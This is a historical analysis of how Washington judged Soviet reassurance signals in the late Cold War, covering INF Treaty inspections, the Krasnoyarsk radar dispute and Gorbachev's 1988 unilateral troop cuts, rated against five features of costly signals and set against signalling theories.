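The United States had been asking for on-site inspection for more than thirty years when the Soviet Union accepted a limited form of it in the Stockholm Document of September 1986. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 2019), this agreement among 35 states allowed teams of four officers to inspect large military exercises. The host could not refuse, but a country could inspect any given state outside its own alliance only once a year. Only five inspections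 took place in 1987. The document gave foreign officers the right to enter Soviet territory, but it allowed far less access than the INF Treaty, which entitled the two countries to more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

The INF system started with a data exchange. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bases as of 1 November 1987, with map coordinates and a diagram of each operating base. The Soviet Union declared nine SS-20s and nine launchers at Postavy, in what is now Belarus. Both countries updated the lists when the treaty came into force and every six months afterwards.

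In July and August 1988, inspectors checked the lists at 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, some of them in allied countries. American teams carried out 129 of these baseline inspections, and Richter reports that the results generally confirmed the declared figures. Inspectors also measured and weighed each type of missile so that later teams could recognize it.

Each country could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there, so a commander with something to hide would have had very little time to move it.

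Such visits were better at catching a large violation than a small one. Suppose that Moscow had kept banned missiles at one of its 130 declared sites and that American teams picked 20 different sites at random each year. They would have had a 15% chance of visiting that site in one year and a 39% chance over three. If the missiles had been at five sites, the chance of visiting at least one of them in a single year would have been 57%. Inspectors could not find missiles at an undeclared site, because they had no right to go there.

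Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. Before each elimination they confirmed the type and number of missiles, and afterwards the team leader and a Soviet official signed a record of the result. The United States sent 129 teams to observe eliminations between 1988 and 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By the last explosion, in May 1991, the United States had made more than 400 inspections of all kinds and the Soviet Union more than 230.

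Votkinsk needed permanent inspectors because an SS-20 might leave the plant disguised as an SS-25. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only 20 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant, patrolled its perimeter and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could X-ray railcars and, eight times a year, have a canister opened to see the missile inside. In return, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II rocket motors.

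The arrangement at Votkinsk nearly broke down one March, when Soviet officials barred the Americans from scanning three railcars. The officials objected to how the X-ray system stored data and to its safety procedures. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and experts settled the dispute in five days of meetings. Richter reports no further trouble at the gates. Inspections under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001, although the ban itself had no end date.

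### Why missiles were easy to verify

Several things made the missiles easier to inspect. They and their launchers were large and needed special vehicles, trained crews and bases. The two countries kept them at about 160 sites, so inspectors could visit nearly all of the sites in two months. The final assembly plant had a fence and a limited number of gates.

The treaty was easier to verify mainly because both sides had agreed to keep none of the missiles it covered. Under the formula from Iceland, Moscow could have kept 33 SS-20s with 99 warheads, along with a factory to service them and crews to practise firing them. An inspector who found an SS-20 would then have had to work out whether it exceeded the limit. Under the treaty, any SS-20 left after the destruction period was a violation. The treaty also banned flight tests, which satellites could watch for, and without tests a hidden stock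 of missiles would become less reliable each year. These conditions are hard to reproduce for AI, where permitted and forbidden training runs can use the same chips.

Each side still kept much from the other. Inspectors could not enter the Votkinsk or Magna plants. At missile bases they could examine a missile only from the outside, and their escorts operated the cameras. Removing the warheads and guidance systems before destruction kept those designs secret. The treaty also exempted the sites from which both countries launched research rockets. During the negotiations, the United States had dropped its own proposal for inspections at any suspect site, partly because military officials and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors at their own sites. The new American inspection agency also had a deputy director for counterintelligence, whom the head of the FBI selected.

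The treaty also had gaps. It covered only American and Soviet missiles, and in 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had quietly supplied SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before signing. Those missiles were outside the inspection system. The discovery showed that a government could keep to a well-policed limit while concealing something closely related to it, though it did not show that the declared Soviet numbers were false.

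### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

While Moscow was negotiating the INF Treaty, it was violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inland could help direct a missile defence. Soviet officials said the station was for tracking objects in space. In December 1985 Reagan reported that Moscow had violated the ABM Treaty and six other agreements, according to *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (Schneider, 2026), an article by a critic of Soviet and Russian compliance.

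In September 1987, three months before the INF signing, Moscow let a group from the US House of Representatives walk through the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar. The visitors doubted that it was suited to directing a missile defence. Their visit could not settle the dispute, because the violation lay in the radar's location and orientation, which satellites had already shown. In October 1989 Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the ABM Treaty.

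The radar project began before Gorbachev took power, but his government had defended it for more than four years. An American official in 1987 had good reason to think that Moscow would still lie about a treaty when doing so served its interests. The episode also shows why detection is only part of verification. Washington knew about the radar six years before Moscow admitted the violation, but the dispute dragged on because the radar's legality depended partly on its purpose. The INF Treaty left much less room for such disputes because it banned missiles by type, regardless of their intended use.

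### Tanks and missiles

Western critics of the treaty worried more about what would happen if both sides complied than about cheating. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks and artillery in Europe than NATO, which relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to make up the difference. In a joint newspaper article in April 1987, former president Richard Nixon and his secretary of state Henry Kissinger argued that withdrawing the missiles should be tied to correcting that imbalance. General Bernard Rogers, who was about to retire as NATO's supreme commander, also objected publicly.

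Defenders replied that NATO would still have thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, on aircraft and in shorter-range systems, and that American submarines and the British and French forces remained. The treaty also removed Soviet missiles that would have been useful in a conventional war. Richter notes that the SS-12 and SS-23 threatened NATO's own missile bases. One of NATO's five original conditions for an agreement was that it should not harm the alliance's conventional defence.

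This was a good answer to the claim that the treaty left Western Europe defenceless, but a weaker one to the question of Soviet intentions. Soviet leaders who hoped to intimidate Western Europe with their army would have welcomed the removal of American missiles, because Soviet tanks would then have counted for more. The treaty could not rule out such a plan, and Gorbachev did not address the tanks until he announced his troop cuts a year later.

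### How the treaty rates

| Feature | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partial | Moscow lost useful missiles, but it removed the Pershing II and kept its army and intercontinental missiles |
| Irreversibility | Strong for a large force, partial for a small one | Hundreds of missiles would have taken years to replace, but warheads and a working factory remained |
| Verifiability | Strong | Inspectors watched the destruction and could return for 13 years, though only to declared sites |
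| Asymmetry | Strong | Moscow gave up about four warheads for each American one, in a class where it led |
| Consistency with domestic change | Partial | Political reform had begun, but it was recent and the government still defended the Krasnoyarsk radar |

The rating for cost might be higher if it were based on Soviet politics instead of military power. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a dissertation on Soviet signals during the Cold War, argues that officials believe a rival's reassurance when its leaders risk their own position by defying a powerful group such as the military. Bowen does not test this argument on the INF Treaty, but the treaty seems to fit it, because many Soviet officers resented the loss of the SS-23 in particular. However, much of the evidence of their anger came out later, and Gorbachev had strengthened his position in May 1987 by dismissing his defence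 minister after a West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square.

Gorbachev may not have thought that disarming would make the Soviet Union much less secure. Savranskaya (2014), in *Bringing Down the Walls*, quotes a January 1986 diary entry by Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy aide. Chernyaev believed that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". The entry fits Yoder's point that a signal need not hurt an honest sender. It is also good evidence that Gorbachev was sincere, although American officials could not read it at the time.

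Observers could see that Gorbachev was freeing well-known dissidents, but these releases were not wholly independent evidence. Savranskaya writes that before the Iceland summit Gorbachev was willing to free the dissidents Sakharov and Yuri Orlov, provided nobody publicly linked this to American demands. The United States had asked for such releases, and a leader who only wanted a better negotiating climate might have granted them too. The wider loosening of censorship was harder to explain that way.

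### What changes when a step is negotiated

Unlike the test moratorium, the INF Treaty gave the United States roughly what it had proposed in 1981, so the American signature is weak evidence of trust in Gorbachev. A president who believed Gorbachev was hostile could still have welcomed a deal that removed 1,846 Soviet missiles while American inspectors watched.

Negotiation also makes a concession safer to offer. Moscow did not have to disarm first, because the United States was destroying missiles too, and the treaty limited both sides to the same number of deployed intermediate-range warheads from late 1990 until all were eliminated. In Kydd's terms, this keeps the risk below the level at which a benign but frightened state would refuse to make the concession. But a hostile state also has more reason to take part, since it gets something in return. Moscow therefore revealed most about its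 intentions when it accepted terms it had little need to accept if it only wanted the Pershings gone, such as scrapping the SS-20s in Asia.

Inspection was the other such term, and it would have been hard to get without a treaty. A government acting alone can invite visitors, as Moscow did at Krasnoyarsk, but it chooses what they see and can stop inviting them. The treaty gave American officers the right to return for 13 years to sites they chose from an agreed list. This was a large change for the Soviet military. Votkinsk had been a closed city, but from July 1988 a resident team of Americans counted the missiles that left it.

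## Gorbachev's unilateral troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. He did not ask the West for a matching cut. The INF Treaty, signed the previous December, had left the Soviet lead in tanks and artillery untouched, as its Western critics complained. The new cuts would reduce that lead.

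### What Gorbachev promised

According to the transcript, *Mikhail Gorbachev’s Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*, he made these commitments:

- Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband.
- Soviet forces in those three countries would shrink by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks.
- Assault-landing units and the units that cross rivers under fire would also leave.
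- The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure.
- In Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union together, Soviet forces would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.
- Forces in Soviet Asia would shrink substantially, and many of the troops in Mongolia would go home.

Gorbachev said that 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave Eastern Europe, but some accounts of the speech give other figures. Bowen writes that 240,000 troops were to leave, and a same-day report in the Los Angeles Times (1988) had "tens of thousands of tanks" leaving. The correct figures appear in the transcript, in the Wilson Center's *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* and in the Soviet Mission's English version, which the newspaper printed the next day in *U.N. Address* (1988).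 Bowen's number may come from a wider count that included the western Soviet Union, but Gorbachev gave no such total. He said that forces would also shrink in the European and Asian parts of the Soviet Union and in Mongolia, but he did not divide the other 450,000 troops among these areas.

Soviet leaders had first planned to trade these cuts for Western ones. In May 1988 Gorbachev mentioned a Warsaw Pact proposal to Reagan under which each side would remove 500,000 troops. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Soviet leaders still saw the cut that summer as part of a mutual reduction. They gradually realised that they would not get a treaty before the next American president took office. Gorbachev then offered the cut unilaterally.

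Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, opposed one-sided cuts, as did much of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Bowen reports that Gorbachev won their consent by outlining his plan without the numbers. American analysts had not expected the cut. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told senators that if his office had predicted it a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". His analysts had struggled to get even a cut of 50,000 to 60,000 troops considered as a possibility.

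### Why the tanks mattered more than the headcount

A cut in troop numbers is weak evidence of a country's intentions. An army of several million can dismiss half a million clerks, labourers and half-trained conscripts and still keep everything it would use in an attack. A rival also needs to know how large the army was to begin with in order to judge the cut. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops in 1956, American officials doubted it partly because they were unsure how large his forces were.

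Gorbachev cut a larger share of his weapons than of his troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* put the cuts at about 10% of his troops but 18% of his tanks, 18% of his combat aircraft and 27% of his artillery. The gap was wider in Eastern Europe, where another article in the paper, *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, estimated that he was withdrawing about 10% of Soviet troops but more than 40% of the tank divisions, or 6 out of 14. The tank division percentage is approximate because the article's count included one division in Poland and none in Hungary, although Gorbachev had named Hungary.

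By the same figures, Gorbachev was removing one tank from Eastern Europe for every 10 soldiers, whereas the Soviet forces as a whole had about one tank for every 90 people. The Soviet total includes sailors and missile crews, which exaggerates the difference, but he was clearly withdrawing much more than spare manpower.

An invasion of West Germany would have depended on tank divisions close enough to the border to advance before NATO mobilised, and on troops who could cross rivers after the defenders had blown up the bridges. A defending army also needs tanks, for counter-attacks, but it has much less use for units that force river crossings in another country. Giving up these forces would therefore have been a greater loss to a Soviet leadership that planned to attack than to one that did not, which is the condition for a costly signal.

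The Warsaw Pact would still have more tanks and artillery than NATO after the cuts. *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, put the Pact's remaining advantage between the Atlantic and the Urals at 2 to 1 in tanks and 2.5 to 1 in artillery. William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the advantage in both would fall from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard 1988). In September 1989 an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Pact could still attack and that the cuts would merely "extend the preparation time". That delay would help NATO by giving it more warning and more time to bring in reinforcements.

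### Watching the divisions leave

Gorbachev acted alone, so no treaty gave Western inspectors the right to check the withdrawals. The step was still easier to observe than most, because satellites could photograph the large, known bases where tank divisions were kept and the many trains needed to move thousands of tanks home. In October 1989 American intelligence reported that the reductions in Eastern Europe were consistent with Gorbachev's commitment and would significantly weaken Soviet forces there. It also reported that most of what Moscow was doing "makes military sense". A leadership that wanted a smaller and more modern army might have made many of the same changes.

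It was harder to find out what happened to the tanks afterwards. The Heritage Foundation asked whether Moscow would station them further back, store them or destroy them, and Gorbachev had not said. The planned cut of 450,000 troops from elsewhere was harder still to check, because satellite images don't show how many conscripts report for duty.

### Reforms at home

Gorbachev spent a long passage of the speech on changes inside the Soviet Union. The legislature had just amended the constitution and passed a new election law. Other laws were planned on freedom of conscience, independent associations and glasnost, his policy of more open public discussion. He said nobody was still in prison for political or religious beliefs, and he promised time limits on the secrecy rules that officials cited to stop people from emigrating. Soviet troops had been leaving Afghanistan since May.

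Gorbachev also tied the cuts to a new military doctrine, "reasonable sufficiency", under which a country keeps enough forces to repel an attack but not enough to launch one. He had introduced the idea at a party congress in early 1986, and the Warsaw Pact adopted it in May 1987. Civilian researchers at Moscow's foreign policy institutes had argued for a more defensive version than the generals wanted. Bowen describes their influence as a break with the past, when the military had a near monopoly on such debates.

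Some American officials took the reforms seriously. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan withdrew his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and credited Gorbachev for the changes under way. On the day of the UN speech, Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush had lunch with Gorbachev on Governors Island in New York, where Reagan told him that the United States supported his reforms. In an intelligence estimate of April 1989, analysts accepted that Gorbachev was sincere about reform, though some thought his foreign policy was largely a way to gain breathing space.

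Reforms like these are informative because they are aimed mainly at a domestic audience. According to Bowen, Gorbachev relaxed the limits on speech to gain public support against a bureaucracy that was resisting him. An American observer could suspect that Moscow had designed the troop cuts to impress the West, but would find it harder to explain glasnost that way. The reforms also gave journalists, researchers and elected deputies more freedom to expose any secret plan to rearm or object to its cost.

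The domestic evidence had weaknesses too. Several of the laws were still drafts in December 1988, and a leader who wanted to move money from the army to civilian industry might have cut troops whatever his foreign policy aims were. Soviet secrecy also persisted. In the same speech Gorbachev offered to turn the Krasnoyarsk radar into an international space centre, but his government took another ten months to admit that the radar broke the ABM Treaty.

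### Bowen's nine signals

The troop cuts are one of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance that Bowen examined to find out why American officials believed some and not others. He left out the Stalin years because historians still disagree about Stalin's aims. He chose three examples of each of three kinds of signal from the years after 1953, and made sure they included both successes and failures and spanned several American administrations.

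For each case, Bowen first used Soviet documents and historical studies to establish whether Moscow was sincere. He then recorded what the leading American officials thought of the Soviet Union beforehand, and followed their discussions through State Department records, the National Archives and presidential libraries. He counts a signal as a success if officials believed it was genuine, even if they did not change their wider view of Soviet intentions.

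| Kind of signal | Officials believed it | Officials did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control (tying hands) | SALT I (1972), SALT II (1979) | Proposal of 10 May 1955 |
| Unilateral troop cuts (sunk costs) | 1960, 1988 | 1956 |
| Agreements to reduce tension | Helsinki Accords (1975) | Austrian State Treaty (1955), Basic Principles Agreement (1972) |

Bowen's explanation is that officials look at who will suffer if a concession fails. An authoritarian leader can often shift the harm onto the population, so even a large sacrifice by the country may not seem to prove much. Officials find a signal more convincing when the leader's own position is at stake. One of Bowen's examples is the 1979 Vienna summit, where President Jimmy Carter asked for a commitment to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko began to answer, but Leonid Brezhnev,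 the Soviet leader, cut him off and agreed. Bowen takes this as a sign that Brezhnev was personally committed to the treaty and willing to face dissent over it.

Under the theory, officials give a leader no credit if they think he is conceding because he is already weak. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed the 1956 cut for this reason. Officials also doubt that a policy will last if the leader takes so great a risk that he may lose power. The political risk therefore has to lie somewhere in between, like the size of the first step in Kydd's game.

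Bowen tested this idea against two others. The first was that officials believe signals that match their existing opinion of the sender. He found that such opinions did matter, but mostly as a reason to dismiss a signal. The second was that meeting a leader in person creates trust, but he found only limited support for it.

Bowen's evidence for political risk is suggestive but inconclusive. By his own account, the Nixon administration almost ignored the Basic Principles Agreement, although Soviet leaders had taken political risks for it. In April 1956, Khrushchev asked Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, how the United States would respond to a Soviet cut of a million men. Stassen doubted that the Soviet military would agree, and Khrushchev replied that the government "would handle its generals". Bowen cites the exchange as evidence that Khrushchev was willing to risk opposition,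 but Washington did not believe the cut that followed. Stassen could also have heard the remark as a boast that the generals posed no danger.

The theory can fit many outcomes after the fact, because an unbelieved signal may have involved too little risk, too much risk or a leader who was already weak. Bowen makes a similar complaint about costly signalling, whose defenders can always answer that a failed signal was not costly enough. Political risk is also hard to separate from size, since a bigger cut usually angers more officers. Bowen says that the size and publicity of the 1960 and 1988 cuts made them impossible to ignore. The documents he quotes for 1988 clearly show that officials worried about Gorbachev's survival, but they contain less direct evidence that officials believed him because he was taking a risk.

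### Khrushchev's larger cut

In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would dismiss 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers. It was his fourth cut in five years, and the four together would reduce Soviet forces from 5.7 million to about 2.4 million. The 1960 cut would remove a third of the remaining troops, compared with a tenth for Gorbachev's cut in 1988, and Khrushchev had hardly consulted the military. Officers opposed it so strongly that he had to strengthen the party's political supervision of the army.

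American officials read Khrushchev's announcement accurately. CIA director Allen Dulles accepted his figures and told the National Security Council that the speech seemed to rule out general war as a deliberate Soviet policy. Over the following year, American intelligence saw the Soviet army shrink from 175 divisions to about 140, at least half of them below full strength.

Yet the administration's view of Soviet intentions hardly changed. Khrushchev had created a separate missile force a month before the speech, and he presented nuclear missiles as a replacement for the soldiers, although he had only four operational intercontinental missiles. Officials therefore thought the threat had changed in kind more than it had shrunk. Khrushchev had also given the Western powers an ultimatum over Berlin in 1958, and that dispute was still unresolved. In April 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates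 wrote that he saw "no fundamental change" in the threat to the city. Two weeks later, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that Eisenhower had sent to learn more about Soviet missiles, and the summit planned for that month collapsed.

Khrushchev's cut was much larger by headcount than Gorbachev's, but it had less influence. Unlike Khrushchev's, the 1988 cut removed forces that directly threatened Western Europe and did not replace them with a new weapon. The Soviet Union was also opening up by then. In Khrushchev's time, Eisenhower had blamed the Soviet system for "maintaining a closed society", and the United States had to rely on flights over Soviet territory to check what it was told.

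### The cuts on the five features

On the day of the speech, the cuts were only a promise. The ratings for irreversibility and verifiability are therefore based on what officials could see by late 1989, when the withdrawals were under way.

| Feature | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Strong for a surprise attack, partial for a long war | Moscow gave up forward tank and river-crossing units but kept a large lead in numbers |
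| Irreversibility | Partial | Rebuilding and returning six divisions would take time and be visible, but tanks might be in storage and no treaty prevented it |
| Verifiability | Strong in Eastern Europe, partial elsewhere | Satellites could watch whole divisions leave, but could not confirm the total of 500,000 |
| Asymmetry | Strong | Moscow asked for no matching cut and made its reductions where it was ahead |
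| Consistency with domestic change | Strong | The cuts fitted a new doctrine, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and political reforms that were risky for the leadership |

Bowen also reports that the cuts were 20% larger than the largest cuts the West had demanded in earlier talks on forces in Europe. The asymmetry rating excludes this comparison because it may depend on his mistaken figure for Eastern Europe.

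### Why Bush waited

Scholars of signalling, including Kydd, often treat the UN speech as a turning point, but George Bush, the incoming president, did not respond to it as one. At lunch on Governors Island, Gorbachev told Bush that he had no need to be suspicious, and Bush replied that he wanted time to work out his own policy. The National Security Archive (2018) describes the new administration as reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance" and was using a peace offensive to do it. In May, Bush told an audience in Texas that "promises are never enough".

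Bowen finds that both men understood the cuts as a genuine attempt at reassurance. They held back partly because Gorbachev might not last. He had angered the military and party conservatives, and they might remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues had removed Khrushchev in 1964. His successor might then reverse everything. In April 1989 the CIA warned that domestic crises could lead to temporary reversals in Soviet foreign policy.

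An official could believe Gorbachev and still not trust the Soviet Union. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official thinks there is an 80% chance that Gorbachev is sincere and a 50% chance that he will stay in power, and expects any successor to be hostile. The chance of dealing with a benign Soviet leader in a few years is then only 40%. If Gorbachev had taken smaller risks, the official might have been 70% sure of his sincerity and 80% sure of his survival, which would raise that chance to 56%. In the single-round version of Kydd's game, a benign state cooperates only if it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to be benign, so the bolder gesture would have been less effective.

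The risk that a successor would reverse Gorbachev's policies also gives more value to cuts that are hard to undo. A new leader would have needed far longer to put six disbanded tank divisions back into Eastern Europe than to renounce Gorbachev's speeches. Bush's administration sought this kind of protection in a presidential directive of September 1989, which called for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that "can only be reversed at great cost".

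According to Bowen, Bush began to revise his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a year after the speech. By then democratic movements had spread through Eastern Europe, and the talks at Malta reassured Bush that Moscow was unlikely to use force against them. The Soviet Union had also made serious proposals for a treaty on conventional forces, so the troop cuts were at most one reason he changed his mind.

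## How much the five features explain of Washington's change of mind

In 1985 American officials treated the halt in Soviet nuclear testing as publicity. By the end of 1988 Reagan had withdrawn the phrase "evil empire" and, according to Bowen, his successor accepted the troop cuts as a genuine attempt at reassurance. The table shows the ratings of the three steps alongside Washington's response.

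| | Test moratorium, 1985–87 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Troop cuts, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak at first, later partial | Partial | Strong for a surprise attack, partial for a long war |
| Irreversibility | Weak | Strong for a large force, partial for a small one | Partial |
| Verifiability | Partial | Strong | Strong in Eastern Europe, partial elsewhere |
| Asymmetry | Weak as an offer, partial in practice | Strong | Strong |
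| Consistency with domestic change | Weak at first, partial by the end of 1986 | Partial | Strong |
| American response | Refusal, and private talk of propaganda | Signature, on roughly the terms Reagan offered in 1981 | Belief, but a year's delay in acting on it |

The moratorium was not strong on any of the five features, while the treaty was strong on three and the troop cuts on four, counting partly strong ratings. This fits the theory, but it also suggests that a step need not be strong on every feature. American officials accepted the treaty although Moscow gave up only a moderate amount, and they believed in the troop cuts although no agreement prevented Moscow from reversing them. Verifiability and asymmetry are the only features on which both the treaty and the troop cuts were strong. Those two features were not enough in 1960, when American officials believed Khrushchev's one-sided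 troop cut was real but hardly changed their view of Soviet aims.

Hindsight may also have influenced the ratings. Anyone who knows that the INF Treaty succeeded will find its strengths easier to see.

### Kydd's reading of American opinion

Kydd (2000) applied his theory to Gorbachev's strategy, and *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) summarises the results. Kydd sampled politicians, analysts, commentators and newspaper editorials rather than following one official's beliefs over time. He found that the Soviet proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments had little effect on their views. Opinion changed after Moscow accepted the American terms for the INF Treaty, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its army and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Liberals changed their minds, and so did conservatives such as Reagan and Shultz. This shared shift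 is Kydd's best evidence, because people who start with opposed views and move in the same direction are probably reacting to the same events.

The chronology does not fit well with an account based mainly on military sacrifice. In his 2005 book, Kydd called the INF Treaty the first important costly signal, but some officials had begun to reconsider before Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. Shultz later wrote that Sakharov's release in December 1986 impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Matlock thought that Shevardnadze's efforts, beginning in 1987, to change how the Soviet system treated human rights probably did most to convince Shultz that he and Shevardnadze had compatible goals. A senior CIA analyst put the turning point in the summer and autumn of 1988, when a party conference approved political reforms and Gorbachev removed several conservatives from high office.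 Until then, the analyst said, sceptics could still argue that the country would drift back to the system of the Brezhnev years. Gorbachev announced the troop cuts that December, after these changes.

These are memories, and people who know how events turned out may remember their doubts fading earlier than they did. Still, some political scientists conclude that domestic reform started the process and made the arms agreements possible. They point out that even a frightened government can safely make bold reforms at home, because a rival can do little to exploit them. Freeing Sakharov, for example, did not weaken the Soviet military. If they are right, consistency with domestic change matters more than most writing on costly signals implies.

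Walsh objects instead that signalling models treat a state as a single player, which implies that a government that has come to trust its rival should cooperate on everything. The United States agreed to reshape NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow, but it offered little economic aid, which the Soviet Union arguably needed more. Walsh attributes the difference to domestic politics. Bush and the Democratic majority in Congress had similar aims on security, but Bush wanted to give less aid than Congress did and was able to block more. The five features can therefore help explain officials' beliefs more than US actions.

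### Osgood's GRIT and the missing replies

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for reducing hostility that he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival does, and openly invites a response in kind. The step should be clear and easy to check, and the first side keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the first side takes a slightly bigger step. If the rival does nothing, the first side tries several more times before giving up.

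In Kydd's game, a step is persuasive because a hostile state would not want to take it. GRIT relies more on repetition, since a rival can explain away one gesture more easily than a long and consistent series. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, similarly argued that distrust leads officials to dismiss cooperative signals even when both sides would prefer an agreement. She proposed either a series of small agreements that let each side test the other with little at risk, or unilateral concessions that form part of a consistent policy.

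The political scientist Alan Collins argued in 1998 that Gorbachev's conduct fitted GRIT. The sequence of events supports his argument. Gorbachev froze missile deployments, stopped nuclear tests and extended the halt three times without a response, and later announced much larger cuts on a fixed timetable. Richard Bitzinger had already raised doubts in a 1994 article, asking in its title whether arms control succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral actions or in spite of them.

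GRIT depends on reciprocation, and Washington seldom reciprocated. The moratorium followed Osgood's instructions most closely of the three steps, yet it did the least to change official opinion. A defender of GRIT could reply that the early gestures softened opinion in Congress, which made later offers harder for the administration to refuse. The House vote of August 1986 against most nuclear testing gives this some support.

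The clearest exchange of unilateral steps came in the autumn of 1991. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar measures just over a week later. By then the two governments trusted each other a good deal, so GRIT may work better for extending trust than for creating it.

### Could a bankrupt rival be sincere?

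The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because it could no longer afford to compete. Its economy was falling behind, its army and allies were expensive, and its isolation from international production made it harder to keep up with Western technology.

The growth figures support them. Patman (1999), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and the emergence of ‘New Political Thinking’*, lists the official annual averages for four successive five-year plans:

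- 1966–70: 7.8%
- 1971–75: 5.7%
- 1976–80: 4.3%
- 1981–85: 2.5%, or 1.9% by the CIA's estimate

Some Russian assessments put military spending at more than a quarter of national output. Patman also dates the start of Moscow's rethinking to late 1982, more than two years before Gorbachev took power, which suggests that the pressure did not depend on him. Reagan's military build-up added to the pressure, though most of the Soviet military burden was already in place when he took office.

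Economic decline can explain why Moscow wanted relief, but it doesn't explain as well which concessions Moscow chose. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) compares two disputes from the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO but would not return the Kurile Islands to Japan. Japan was about as powerful as Germany and also offered economic help, and the islands mattered less to Soviet security than East Germany did. Forsberg concludes that Gorbachev had come to trust the Germans but not the Japanese. However, the Soviet position in East Germany was collapsing, while Soviet control of the islands was secure. Refusing Germany would therefore have been much harder than refusing Japan, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against the economic explanation than it first appears.

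Decline poses a more serious problem for anyone trying to read a rival's intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile. If a benign government would cut its army 80% of the time and a hostile one 20%, a cut should raise the observer's confidence that the rival is benign from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the rival is short of money, so that it would cut 90% of the time if benign and 60% if hostile. The same cut should then raise that confidence only to 60% (0.9 divided by 1.5).

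The details of a cut can restore some of that information. A hostile government that only needed to save money could have kept the forward tank divisions that Gorbachev withdrew, and it would not have had to let American inspectors live beside the Votkinsk missile plant.

Economic need and good intentions can also go together. That June, Snyder (1988) argued in *The Gorbachev Revolution* that Gorbachev was doing more than buying time until his country recovered its strength. He traced Soviet expansion to domestic institutions that Stalin had built to industrialise quickly under threat, especially a militant party and an economy geared to military production. The Soviet economy had since run out of idle labour and materials, so further growth required more efficient production, more foreign trade and lasting calm abroad. Gorbachev therefore had to break the power of the groups that had benefited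 from confrontation, and their defeat would make it harder to return to the old policy.

Snyder was less sure about the army. He suspected that Soviet civilian leaders might care more about announcing a defensive doctrine than carrying it out, and he warned that a more conservative colleague could take over a reduced version of the reforms. The 1989 withdrawals partly eased the first doubt but not the second.

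### Leaders and intelligence agencies

Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, gives the most weight to personal contact. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that helps them read each other's signals correctly. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, and eleven months later in Iceland they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Both meetings came before the INF Treaty and the troop cuts, so neither step can explain why the talks went so far.

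But Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before he met Gorbachev, and he still refused to limit his missile shield afterward. Bush's case is also difficult for Wheeler, since the 1988 lunch changed little and the Malta meeting coincided with the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Bowen found only limited support for the effect of personal meetings. Forsberg's comparison concerns Gorbachev's trust in other governments, so it provides no evidence about their trust in him.

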